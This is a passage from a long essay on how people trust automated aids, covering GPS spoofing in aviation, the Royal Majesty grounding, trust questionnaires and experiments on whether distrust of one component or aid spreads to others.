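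EASA advises crews to monitor their position with navigation aids that don't use satellites, to compare satellite time with other clocks, and to follow the manufacturer's instructions for detecting and handling spoofing in their type of aircraft. It also tells airlines to check, before an aircraft enters an affected area, that the backup for any inoperative system doesn't depend on satellites. A similar check on the *Royal Majesty* would have exposed the weakness in the autopilot's alarm. The advice is not mandatory because EASA does not currently consider the problem an "unsafe condition" that would justify a binding directive.

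The GPS Spoofing Workgroup gives more detailed advice, which it says should not override the procedures of manufacturers or airlines. Its advice amounts to piecemeal trust in the terrain warning system. Crews should obey every basic warning without delay, because these warnings rely on the radio altimeter, which doesn't use GPS. They should expect false warnings from the look-ahead function and may switch it off at cruising altitude if their company's procedures allow.

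The procedure requires the crew to know which systems receive which data. Many pilots can disconnect GPS from the flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along its route, but this doesn't stop false data from reaching the terrain warning system. Crews also have to remember to switch everything back on. The workgroup suggests setting reminders by waypoint or coordinates instead of time, since the aircraft's clock may be wrong.

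A manager at a European airline described a simpler rule to the news agency AFP, in Thai PBS World's *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots*. His crews carry out the emergency manoeuvre at the first alarm, even if they think it is false, and then investigate. If the alarm comes back and they have found no danger, they turn it off and rely on the remaining systems. This keeps crews from dismissing an alarm too quickly, but it depends on the first investigation's findings still being true at the second alarm, when the aircraft may be over different terrain.

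### The price of ignoring a real warning

As a made-up example, suppose that an airline's crews hear 1,000 terrain warnings in a year. The radio altimeter causes 20 of them, of which 10 are genuine. The look-ahead function causes the other 980, of which 10 are also genuine. A pilot who lumps all the warnings together learns only that 2 per cent are genuine, and misses that radio altimeter warnings are genuine half the time and look-ahead warnings about 1 per cent of the time.

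Near the ground, even a 1 per cent chance that a warning is real is far too high to ignore. Pilots should obey a warning whenever the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm of a crash, exceeds the harm of a needless climb. If a crash is 100,000 times as bad as a needless climb, they should obey any warning with more than one chance in 100,000 of being real. At 32,000 feet, the chance is effectively zero because no mountain reaches that height, and the crew can confirm their altitude with an altimeter that measures air pressure. On approach to an airport among hills, the crew can't rule out high ground this way.

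A long run of false alarms in cruise gives a crew good reason to disregard the next one in cruise but almost no reason to disregard one on approach, though people may well carry the habit over. *400% increase in GPS spoofing*, from the flight operations association OPSGROUP, reports that crews are losing trust in a device they used to regard as exceptionally reliable, and that many are switching it off. A later report from OPSGROUP's spoofing workgroup, quoted in AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024), names the degraded terrain warning system as the greatest safety concern and describes an "increasing normalization of risk". Workgroup members feared that this could undo decades of progress in preventing crashes into terrain. These worries come from experienced people and deserve weight, but they do not measure how often a crew would ignore a genuine warning.

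Switching off the look-ahead function also means the crew may get warnings later. They keep the basic warnings, but these rely on a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below and can't detect a cliff several miles ahead.

Spoofing can corrupt a GPS receiver's settings without damaging its hardware, so the receiver can still misbehave after the aircraft has left the affected area and the true signals have returned. False terrain warnings may come hours later. According to the GPS Spoofing Workgroup, in most cases only a hard reset guarantees that the receiver works properly again. A crew that was right at first to trust the receiver and doubt only its input should doubt both until someone resets it.

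### Accident, intent and independent evidence

| | Royal Majesty | Stuxnet's earlier routine | Spoofing in aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Loose cable | Deliberate sabotage of the plant | Military signals that also reach airliners |
| False data | Ship's position | Sensor readings | Position, altitude and time |
| Visible sign | Small letters in the chart room | None on the screens | Often obvious, sometimes delayed |
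| Independent evidence | Loran-C, radar, depth, buoys and lights | Only what bypassed the controllers | Radio altimeter, ground beacons, air traffic control |
| What users doubted | The radar, not the GPS | Unknown | The data, and increasingly the warning system |

Whether users detected false data depended less on whether someone had falsified it deliberately than on whether they compared the output with a source that did not share its input. After a cable came loose, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* relied on false positions for a day and a half, whereas captains routinely recognize deliberately forged signals. The ship had several independent sources, but the officers trusted an alarm and a paper chart that both depended on the same false position or the same instruments. At Natanz, the attackers had chosen a point in the system from which they could falsify all the readings that passed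 through a controller.

Intent matters more once users start to check the data, because an attacker who knows which checks people use can try to satisfy them. A fault such as a loose cable stays the same when a crew begins reading the Loran-C. The forged signals that reach airliners are easy to detect partly because the people sending them aren't trying to deceive airline pilots. Someone who was trying to would avoid obvious errors, such as a position that puts a cruising aircraft among hills. The success of crews like Carey's is therefore weak evidence that pilots would notice an attack aimed at them.

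## How can trust in the parts be measured?

The investigators of the *Royal Majesty* grounding had to infer the officers' beliefs from their actions and later testimony. Experimenters can ask people directly, and most use a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications measuring trust in AI use one. The twelve-item scale from the Buffalo project, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in a journal in 2000, is by far the most popular.

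### How the scale came about

Jian and colleagues wanted a scale based on how people understand trust, because earlier questionnaires were based on their writers' theories. They collected words from those questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English supplied more words and rated the original ones, which left a list of 96. Then 120 students rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, some thinking of other people, some of automated systems and some of trust in general. The researchers kept the 30 words with the strongest ratings. Another 30 participants, ten for each kind of trust, rated how similar the words were in all 435 pairs.

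Twelve statements about trust in machines come from a cluster analysis, which groups words that people consider similar. For instance, the words "deception", "lie", "falsity", "betray", "misleading", "phony" and "cheat" became the statement "The system is deceptive". Five statements are negative, and seven are positive, such as "The system is reliable". The respondent rates each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

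The 1998 report gives no rule for combining the answers. Many researchers reverse the answers to the negative statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve. Others calculate separate averages for trust and distrust.

The participants in these studies rated words, not a machine they had used. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of scales for human-robot interaction (2025) found that the original work meets 6 of 13 guidelines for developing a scale, and they could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and wanted further experiments to validate it.

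All twelve statements are about "the system". One of them, "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs", comes close to separating its parts but allows only one answer for all three. An officer who thinks her receiver is excellent but its signals are forged must decide whether "the system" includes the signals, and the researcher never learns what she decided.

### Two users with the same score

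Suppose one user would rate her trust in an aid's equipment at 6 out of 7 and in its data at 3, while another would rate both at 4.5. If each user averages the two when rating "the system", both will give it 4.5. The first user needs a better source of data, but that would remove only some of the second user's doubts, because she has doubts about both the equipment and the data.

Averaging can also hide a change in one person's trust. A training course might teach officers that receivers rarely fail but signals are easy to forge. An officer who rated her trust in both the equipment and the data at 4.5 before the course might rate the equipment 6 and the data 3 afterwards. Her average is still 4.5, so the researcher concludes that the course had no effect, although it changed her trust in both parts as intended.

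The validation that Jian and colleagues proposed would not have exposed this problem. They suggested lowering the quality of an automated system or an information source, then checking that people relied on it less and rated the system lower. If bad information lowered the rating of "the system", the result would count in the scale's favour, even though it would not show whether people blamed the information or the machine.

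### One dimension or two?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because words' ratings for trust and for distrust correlated at −0.95 to −0.96. Scharowski and colleagues tested this assumption with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other, for example by giving wrong answers to simple questions or apparently not slowing down for a pedestrian. Participants then filled in the scale, with "the AI" instead of "the system".

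| Video | Average trust | Average distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, right answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, apparent failure to slow down | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Scharowski and colleagues compared a statistical model in which a single attitude explains all twelve answers with one in which trust and distrust are separate. The single-attitude model met none of the three criteria they relied on. The other model fit better, meeting two of the criteria but missing the third by a wide margin. They recommend calculating separate scores for trust and distrust and never combining them.

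The study's preprint gives a correlation of −0.70 between the two scores, much weaker than the original figure. But the original figure compares words, using ratings averaged over a group of people, which removes individual differences. It shows that words close in meaning to trust are far in meaning from distrust. The later figure compares people's answers about an AI they have just watched, so it bears more directly on whether someone can trust and distrust the same thing.

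McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two groups of answers, but they warn that the split may have come from the wording, since people can respond differently to negative statements whatever their attitude. Because the twelve answers were highly consistent with each other, they consider the scale suitable for measuring trust as a whole. Their argument isn't conclusive, since two distinct but strongly related attitudes would also produce consistent answers.

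Scoring trust and distrust separately might help a little in measuring piecemeal trust. The user who gives the equipment 6 and the data 3 might call the system reliable but also be wary of it, and so score fairly high on both, whereas a user with lukewarm feelings about everything would score in the middle on both. But two high scores would not show which part a user doubted, since she might equally well trust the aid's competence and suspect the company that sells it.

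McGrath and colleagues show that different faults can lower the same trust score. In one of their written scenarios, an AI assistant helps a customer choose a phone plan. Average trust was 5.03 when the assistant had previously recommended a good plan and 3.38 when the recommended plan had poor reception and too little data. In a second study, average trust was 5.09 when the assistant ranked plans by quality and 2.83 when it put sponsored plans first without telling the customer. The scale responds to both incompetence and dishonesty, but someone who saw only a low score could not tell which had caused it.

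Newer questionnaires for AI give more than one score, but they divide trust by the qualities people see in a system. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) uses a scale that separates "human-like trust", which covers benevolence and integrity, from "functionality trust", which covers competence. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports four factors: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. These scales let a user rate an aid's competence, but they don't let her report that its processing is competent and its data are false.

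The original scale may also produce ratings that are too favourable. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that it skews answers towards the positive end, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The order of the statements is one possible cause, since all five negative ones come first and may affect answers to the other seven. A constant bias would matter less in a comparison of two ratings that used the same wording and order, because it would raise both by the same amount.

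### What a rating rests on

Even a well-designed rating records only how trustworthy something seems to the person giving it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory of how people form this impression. It builds partly on the lens model that the Buffalo group used, in which a person judges trustworthiness from cues. Her accuracy depends on whether the cues are relevant and available, and whether she detects them and uses them properly.

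On the *Royal Majesty*, each of these conditions mattered. The navigator's test before departure was relevant to the equipment but could not show whether the data would still be good that afternoon. The letters "DR" on the receiver's screen were relevant and available to anyone who looked, but the officers did not detect them. The second officer noticed that the buoy was missing but used this cue badly, because he blamed the radar.

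Schlicker and colleagues add that one person's assessment becomes a cue for others. For example, an officer may trust a receiver because an inspector has certified it. Mistaken assessments can spread this way as easily as sound ones, especially if the officer assumes that the certificate also covers the signals.

An officer who gives the equipment and the data the same rating may not distinguish between them, or she may distinguish between them but have no separate evidence about the data. To find out which, a researcher should record what the officer could see and ask what she based each rating on.

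### Asking about each part

The obvious alternative is to ask users to rate each part separately. Using all twelve statements for equipment, processing and data would require 36 answers, and some statements would make little sense, since it is hard to say whether a receiver behaves "in an underhanded manner". McGrath and colleagues offer a three-item version, with statements that the user is confident in the AI assistant, that it is reliable and that the user can trust it. Adapted to the three parts, this version would require only nine answers.

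The adapted version would need its own validation, since changing the wording can change what a questionnaire measures. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers modify the questionnaires they use in more than half of publications, and say that researchers rarely test the modified versions.

A harder problem is that the questions may create the distinction they are supposed to measure. Someone who has never thought about the data separately may start to do so when she sees a line for it on the form. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking an open question, such as what she thinks went wrong, before asking for ratings. They can also ask only half the participants for separate ratings and check whether they behave differently from the rest.

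Ratings are most informative when the researcher changes one part and leaves the others alone. Suppose participants learn that somebody has forged the signals, and their average rating of the data falls from 6 to 3 while their rating of the equipment falls from 6 to 5. Their distrust of the data has partly spread to the equipment. Whether that spread is a mistake depends on what they know about the cause.

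### Watching what people do

Measuring behaviour avoids some problems with questionnaires, such as the wording of the statements. *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000) describes an early experiment that combined a trust scale with a measure of how much operators used an aid, while varying the cause of the aid's failures.

People often agree with an aid without relying on it, so a measure of reliance has to separate the two. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants made their own choice, saw the aid's recommendation, and then made a final choice. They also rated their trust after every trial. Suppose a participant's first choice agrees with the aid in 30 of 40 trials, and she switches to its answer in 7 of the other 10. Her final answer matches the aid's in 37 trials, or 92.5 per cent, but she switched in only 70 per cent of the trials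 where they first disagreed.

Switching still measures only reliance on the output, which depends on both the machine and the data. To separate them, an experiment has to let people replace one and keep the other. For example, an officer could choose between processing the same signals with a second receiver and keeping the navigation program but giving it radar bearings. She probably doubts the equipment if she chooses the second receiver, and the data if she chooses the bearings. The two options should take equal time and effort, or she may simply pick the easier one.

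Her choice may also have little to do with trust, because she may be too busy to do anything else or have no other source of position. Schlicker and colleagues point out that what looks like trust may result from time pressure or conformity. Someone who trusts an aid may still do the task herself because a mistake would have serious consequences. Researchers can vary the workload while keeping the aid's reliability the same. If people rely on the aid more when the workload rises but their ratings don't change, the extra reliance probably doesn't come from trust.

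Low stakes cause the opposite problem. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of experimental methods, finds that experiments do not fully incorporate vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude, which are the three elements of trust in its account. A participant who loses nothing when the aid is wrong may accept its answer out of convenience.

### Counting checks on the data

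How often people check the data against independent evidence is a more direct sign that they doubt it. A count of all checks would also include the hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty*, which used the receiver's own coordinates.

People who rarely check don't necessarily trust the data. Let *p* be the probability an officer gives to the data being false, *h* the harm that checking false data would prevent, and *b* the burden of checking. If she weighs these sensibly, she checks when *p* × *h* is greater than *b*. With a harm of 100 and a burden of 1, she checks whenever she thinks the chance of false data is above 1 per cent. If a heavy workload raises the burden to 10, the threshold becomes 10 per cent. An officer who puts the chance at 5 per cent will check in the first case but not in the second, although her opinion of the data is the same.

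Researchers can use this by gradually raising the cost of checking. If she stops checking when the cost reaches 5, she probably puts the chance of false data at about 5 per cent. This assumes she knows the harm, weighs it against the cost and remembers she can check. The participants in Fields' experiment who forgot they could verify information would have looked more trusting than they were.

### Calibration part by part

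To measure calibration for each part, a researcher compares how reliable a person thinks the part is with how reliable it has been. The researcher has to ask for the person's estimate as a probability, because nobody can say what percentage a rating of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 corresponds to.

In the earlier example, the machine works correctly 99 per cent of the time and the data are true 80 per cent of the time, so the aid's output is right 79.2 per cent of the time. A participant might estimate 90 per cent for the machine and 88 per cent for the data, which also multiply to 79.2 per cent. Her calibration to the whole aid would be perfect, but she would underestimate the machine by 9 percentage points and overestimate the data by 8.

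If she learned only whether each final answer was right, she could hardly make better estimates, because a success rate of 79.2 per cent is equally consistent with her estimates and the true figures. For a fair test, she needs feedback about each part, or at least some cue that distinguishes the parts.

With few trials, the rate a participant sees can also differ from the rate researchers programmed. Data that are true 80 per cent of the time will usually be true in 27 to 37 of 40 trials. A participant who estimates 70 per cent may have seen true data in exactly 28 trials, so researchers should compare her estimate with what she saw as well as with the programmed rate.

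Outside the laboratory, maintenance records can provide a failure rate for the equipment. The data often have no such record, because nobody knows how many false reports went unnoticed, and an opponent can change the rate of false reports from one day to the next.

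## Do people keep trust in one part separate from trust in another?

A pump can move the right amount of milk while its display shows the wrong figure. An operator who notices the error might doubt only the display, or also the pump, or even the whole plant. Muir and Moray studied which of these happens in two experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996).

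### One pump, two kinds of fault

In the simulation, raw milk flows into a vat and a pump sends it to a heater. A three-way valve sorts the heated milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised, cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk goes to waste. The operator controls the heating by hand but can set the pump manually or leave it on automatic. Her job is to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry.

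Muir and Moray varied the pump's control (whether it delivered the flow requested) and its display (whether it showed the actual flow). Each could be accurate, wrong by a constant amount, or wrong by a changing amount, which made nine combinations. The participants were six male engineering students.

Any sign of incompetence in the pump lowered operators' trust in it, even when it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one of the pump's functions also spread to its other function, but not to an independent automatic component in the same plant or to other systems. Lee's doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), which repeats the experiment twice, adds that the original experiment found no significant effect for the three-way valve. So the operators' trust was nearly global within the pump, but not across the plant.

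Some of the spread of distrust within the pump may have been sensible, because a fault in the pumping can look the same as a fault in the display. In Lee's version the constant errors are 10 per cent, so an operator who asks for 20 litres a second might see 22 on the display. Either the pump is delivering 22 litres and the display is right, or the pump is delivering 20 and the display is wrong. She has to watch the vat to tell which. If 20 litres a second are flowing in and none is coming back from the heater, the volume in the vat falls by 2 litres a second in the first case and stays constant in the second. An operator who doesn't watch the vat has no grounds for trusting one function more than the other.

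Lee ran the experiment first with twelve male students, and later with six women and six men who were all studying engineering. After excluding people who failed to keep the plant running, Lee had nine participants in the first replication and ten in the second. Both times, a display with random errors lowered overall trust in the pump. In the second replication it also lowered trust in each function when participants rated the two separately, on a scale from 0 to 100:

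| Pump's display | Trust in the control | Trust in the display |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80.8 | 74.8 |
| Always 10% too high | 78.8 | 73.3 |
| Randomly wrong | 69.0 | 59.6 |

Each figure is an average over the three settings of the control. The random error lowered trust in the display by about 15 points and trust in the control by about 12, although it did not affect how the control worked. Roughly four-fifths of the lost trust carried over to the control. The display setting accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in ratings of the control and 7 per cent in ratings of the display.

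The evidence that distrust spreads the other way, from the control to the display, is weaker. When the pump delivered 10 per cent too much milk, trust in the display was 64.5, compared with 71.1 when the control was exact. The effect of the control setting is statistically significant (*p* = 0.01) but accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation. Lee also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compared how well the data fit models with and without the effect, and it favoured the model without the effect by about three to one.

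The faults also differed in their effect on the plant. A constant control error lowered the average performance score from 89.6 to 83.6, while the display errors had no significant effect. Yet participants lost more trust over the pump's display errors than over its control errors. If that holds more widely, false information about a sound machine may reduce trust in it more than a real fault does.

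Ten people are too few to support that conclusion firmly. In the first replication, the separate ratings of the control and the display showed no significant effects. Lee suggests that the engineering students in the second replication were more sensitive to the display, but seven of the participants in the first were from engineering too. With groups this small, chance explains the difference at least as well. Neither replication included questions about the valve, so the finding that distrust did not extend beyond the pump still rests on the original experiment.

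The middle row of the table is odd because a display that always read 10 per cent too high barely reduced trust, although the error was easily large enough to matter. Participants may have noticed the error and learned to correct for it, or they may not have noticed it. If they didn't, an attacker who shifted every reading by the same amount might also go unnoticed.

*Trust in automation. Part II* found that distrust spreads from one function to another, and Lee's second replication supports this. FORRT's record of replications in psychology and related fields lists one replication of the paper and marks it as failed, but the best-known disagreement between the paper and Lee's work concerns a separate finding about how trust develops. Muir and Moray found that a new operator's trust depended first on faith in the pump's future performance, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability.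 In Lee's first replication, dependability mattered most throughout.

The pump only approximates a sound machine with false data. Its display is part of the machine, and the errors arise as information leaves the machine, whereas corrupted input data are false before the machine receives them. Lee also told participants that settings might vary because of "equipment problems in some plants", which gave them a reason to blame the equipment in general.

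### Several aids side by side

The pump experiments tested layers of one component. Most later experiments gave people several aids, made one unreliable, and looked at whether trust in the others changed. These later experiments test system-wide trust against component-specific trust, so they bear only indirectly on whether people separate a machine from its data. A user can compare two aids because each has its own record of success and failure, whereas a receiver and its signals share a single record. If people confuse aids that they can watch separately, they will probably find it even harder to separate parts that they only see working together.

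In an early test of this question, Lee and Moray also used a simulated pasteurisation plant, with three subsystems that participants could run by hand or leave on automatic. One subsystem occasionally failed while the other two worked perfectly. According to Lopez et al., participants' trust in the faulty subsystem could change while their trust in the others stayed the same.

In Keller and Rice's (2009) *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 participants did a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while monitoring two cockpit gauges. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants appeared to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of the system's reliability rather than judge each aid independently.

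*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes the design of Keller and Rice's journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). The aids were right 100, 85 or 75 per cent of the time, and participants could agree with or ignore them. Again, one unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one. Rice and colleagues point out that the sample was small and came from a single university, and that there were only two gauges, so the unreliable aid made up half of the system.

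A simple formula helps to show what such a result means. Suppose a user's estimate of an aid's reliability is

(1 − *w*) × the aid's own record + *w* × the average record of all the aids,

where *w* measures how far she lumps them together. Take two aids that are right 100 and 75 per cent of the time, with an average of 87.5. If *w* is 0, she estimates 100 and 75, which is pure component-specific trust. If *w* is 1, she estimates 87.5 for both, which is pure system-wide trust. If *w* is 0.5, she estimates 93.75 and 81.25. She still knows which aid is better, but she underrates the good one and overrates the bad one.

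Researchers tend to count any drop in trust in the reliable aids as system-wide trust, so the label covers everything from a slight bias to a complete failure to tell the aids apart. Lopez et al. say that an unreliable aid typically lowers trust in the reliable ones, but by less than trust in the unreliable aid falls.

In *Using system-wide trust theory to make predictions about dependence* (2010), Rice and Geels addressed some weaknesses of the two-gauge design. They dropped the flying task and used four gauges, so that three perfect aids could accompany one imperfect aid. The imperfect aid now missed real faults instead of raising false alarms. They also varied how much information and feedback participants received. More of both improved performance, but in almost all conditions participants still depended on the aids as a unit.

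Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, report the same pattern for four gauges with aids that were right either 70 or 100 per cent of the time. They base this on how often participants agreed with each aid. Agreement is a loose measure of reliance, but it should distort the comparison less when the aids do the same job.

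Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight, each with its own aid. One aid was right either 100 or 70 per cent of the time, and when it was less reliable, its errors were either all false alarms or all misses. They report that distrust of this aid still spread to the others, and that it spread more after false alarms than after misses.

Averaging does not easily explain why one bad aid still lowers trust in the others when there are eight gauges. If one aid is right 70 per cent of the time and seven are perfect, the average is 96.25 per cent, so somebody who judged every aid by the average would lower her estimate of the perfect ones by less than four points. With two gauges, the same bad aid would lower her estimate of the good one by 15 points. If people averaged, adding good aids should therefore make the loss of trust hard to detect. One likely reason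 it persists is that failures affect trust more than successes do, so a bad aid has more influence than an average would give it.

This may also explain the difference found between false alarms and misses, though the explanation is a guess. A participant who checks a gauge after a false alarm sees at once that nothing is wrong, but after a miss she may never learn that there was anything to report. If the explanation is right, forged signals that set off terrain warnings would reduce trust in a cockpit's other systems more than a frozen position reading that triggers no alarm, even though the frozen reading may be more dangerous.

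### Imagined failures

Some of the largest effects come from people who never used any aids. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped and the pilot explained that their automation had failed and there was no emergency. In the other, nothing went wrong. Everyone rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens, from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust).

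People who had read about the failure gave lower ratings, even to devices that had not failed. A second study, with 120 people, replaced the aircraft with a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Distrust again spread from the light to other equipment, including the cruise control and the antilock brakes. In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, Winter, Rice and Reid had earlier found the same thing with the oxygen mask story.

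The effect sizes are large, but they don't measure how far distrust spread from the failed device to the other four. Whether participants had read about a failure accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in the flight study and 33 per cent in the car study, after setting aside variation due to the other factors (partial eta squared 0.37 and 0.33). These figures cover all five devices, including the one that failed, and people naturally distrust a fuel light that they have just read is broken.

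Rice and colleagues also looked for traits that predict who loses trust in every device. Sex, age, income, education and familiarity with automation did not. The only significant predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in lost trust in the devices that still worked on the aircraft and 18 per cent in the car. It predicted lost trust in the failed device about as well, at 16 and 15 per cent. So it seems to identify people who react strongly to failure, and is little help in showing whether they can tell one device from another.

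### Evidence that people can tell aids apart

Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, simulated a search-and-rescue mission in which robotic ground vehicles searched an office building for critical signals. Participants worked with two teammates of the same or different reliability. Depending on the condition, they believed the teammates were two humans, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots.

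Participants adjusted both their trust and their reliance to each teammate's actual reliability, which pure system-wide trust would rule out. But one teammate's reliability also biased their view of the other. The size and even the direction of this bias depended on what participants thought the teammates were. Lopez et al. say that in some cases a reliable aid seemed more trustworthy next to an unreliable one. In the formula, *w* was below zero in those cases, because the comparison pushed the two estimates apart.

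After the same obvious mistake, participants were also less likely to accept the next recommendation from a human than from a robot. People's willingness to accept advice can therefore depend on who or what they think is giving it, as well as on the adviser's record.

Lopez et al. tried to encourage people to trust each aid separately by giving each one its own voice. Their 82 participants, all students, adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home. They could move the sliders themselves or leave a room to automation. Half had one voice assistant for the whole house, and half had a separate assistant for each room, each with a different name and voice. For the first 12 trials, the automation worked perfectly in every room. For the next 48, it worked only 60 per cent of the time in the living room and perfectly in the other rooms. When it failed, the assistant announced that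 it could not adjust the living room lights, so participants knew where the fault was.

Participants rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100, once after each block of trials:

| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47.2 | 20.9 | 44.7 | 23.8 |
| Average of the other rooms | 45.8 | 65.2 | 45.0 | 42.0 |

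Trust in the living room fell by more than 20 points in both the one-voice and four-voice groups. Trust in the other rooms rose by almost 20 points with one voice but did not change significantly with four. The difference between the groups was moderate (partial eta squared 0.17 for the interaction of voices, room and reliability).

After the second block, the one-voice group rated the good rooms 44 points above the bad one, while the four-voice group rated them only 18 points higher. The one-voice group therefore distinguished more sharply between the rooms, which means its trust had better resolution, in the sense used earlier. This makes it hard to accept the conclusion of Lopez et al. that four voices may have promoted component-specific trust and one voice system-wide trust. They based that conclusion on the one-voice group's trust in the good rooms, which changed although the rooms'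 reliability did not.

The one-voice group may simply have learned that the other rooms worked. The automation in those rooms had a perfect record, but participants rated their trust in it at only about 46 out of 100 after the first 12 trials, so trust had plenty of room to rise over the next 48. Lopez et al. say this explanation has merit, but reject it because trust changed in rooms whose reliability had stayed the same. Yet people who start out too sceptical of a reliable aid should come to trust it more as they see more evidence, even if the aid itself doesn't change. This explanation would still have to account for why the four-voice group's trust did not rise. The experiment had no third group with all four rooms reliable throughout, which would have shown how much trust rises with practice alone.

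The voices had no significant effect on what people did. Overall, participants used the automation less in the living room and more in the other rooms once the living room became unreliable. Average use in the good rooms rose from 34 to 51 per cent of trials with one voice and stayed at about 35 per cent with four, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to think that a separate voice for each aid leads people to use good aids more.

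### Why distrust spreads

Keeping a separate record for each aid takes effort, so someone flying a drone while watching two gauges may settle for one overall impression. Lopez et al. point out that many of the experiments that found system-wide trust put people under time pressure, or gave them a hard main task or a second task. Participants in the Lopez et al. study worked at their own pace and could easily have done everything by hand.

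But distrust still spread when Rice and Geels removed the second task, so the effect doesn't require people to fly and monitor at once. Effort may still matter, because people with four gauges have more to keep track of than people with two. Comparing gauges with smart homes doesn't settle the question either, since they differ in much more than workload. A better test would use the same aids throughout and change only how busy people are.

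Distrust seems to spread from one machine to another even when they look different. Lopez et al. describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues (2018) in which participants identified targets with the help of four drones. Half the participants had drones that looked alike, and the other half had drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Distrust spread in both groups. Lopez et al. suggest that participants noticed the differences but still thought of each drone as just another drone.

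An aid's function may therefore matter more than its appearance. In the dairy, a pump and a valve do different jobs, and distrust of one did not spread to the other. In the gauge experiments, every aid did the same job. The imagined aircraft seems to be an exception, because an oxygen mask has little in common with an autopilot. But the people who imagined the flight had no experience with either device, while the dairy operators had hours of practice.

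Scarce feedback could explain much of why users pool their trust across aids, and a user who does so early on may be reasoning well. Suppose she has seen an aid give one right answer and one wrong one, while several similar aids have been right 95 per cent of the time. She should expect this aid to be right more than 50 per cent of the time, and her estimate should lean towards the others' record. After 500 answers, she should judge the aid almost entirely by its own record. In the formula, *w* should start high and shrink as evidence comes in.

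In experiments, feedback has at most partly separated people's trust in one aid from their trust in another. Geels and colleagues found that information and feedback improved performance but didn't remove system-wide trust. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) gave people feedback on every aid. According to Lopez et al., this stopped people from trusting all the aids equally, but the bad aid still lowered trust in the good ones. Experience over several days may do more. Lopez et al. name only three studies that ran over multiple days and sessions, two by Lee and Moray and one by Lewandowsky and colleagues, and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. But the long experiments also used different tasks from the short ones, so practice may not be the reason.

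It can also be reasonable to think worse of one device because another has failed, since both may come from the same maker or depend on the same maintenance crew. Suppose half of all makers are careful and sell one faulty device in 100, and the other half are careless and sell 20 in 100. If a buyer knows nothing about the maker, the chance that a device is faulty is 10.5 per cent. If that device turns out to be faulty, the chance that the maker is careless rises to about 95 per cent, and the chance that the next device from that maker is faulty rises to about 19 per cent.

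The passengers in the imagined flight were in roughly this position, since all they knew about the autopilot was that it was on an aircraft whose oxygen masks had just dropped by mistake. It was reasonable for them to lose some trust in the autopilot on that evidence, although Rice and colleagues describe people as "succumbing" to system-wide trust. We can't tell whether they lost too much without knowing how often faults in different parts of an aircraft occur together.

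The same argument is much weaker for participants who watched the aids at work. Suppose a faulty device gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time and a sound one always does. If the second device then gives 20 right answers in a row, which a faulty one would do less than once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that it is faulty drops from 19 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. By then, who made the device should barely affect the buyer's judgement of it. A person who gets clear feedback on a perfect aid and still trusts it less because of a faulty aid beside it is making a mistake, unless she expects it to fail later for a reason that affects both.

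A ship's officer who receives forged satellite signals is more like the dairy operator who sees one wrong number on one display, and has to check the level in the vat to find out which part is at fault, than like someone comparing two neighbouring aids with separate records. The inference from a shared maker doesn't apply to her, because the forger did not build her receiver.

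## How does the situation decide whether an output is believed?

A soldier who sights an unfamiliar vehicle can point a combat identification device at it. The device sends a coded signal, and a friendly vehicle with a working transponder (a radio that answers such signals automatically) sends a coded reply. The device shows "friend" if it receives a reply and "unknown" if it doesn't. Dzindolet and colleagues use this example to argue that "unknown" means something different once friendly forces without transponders enter the area.

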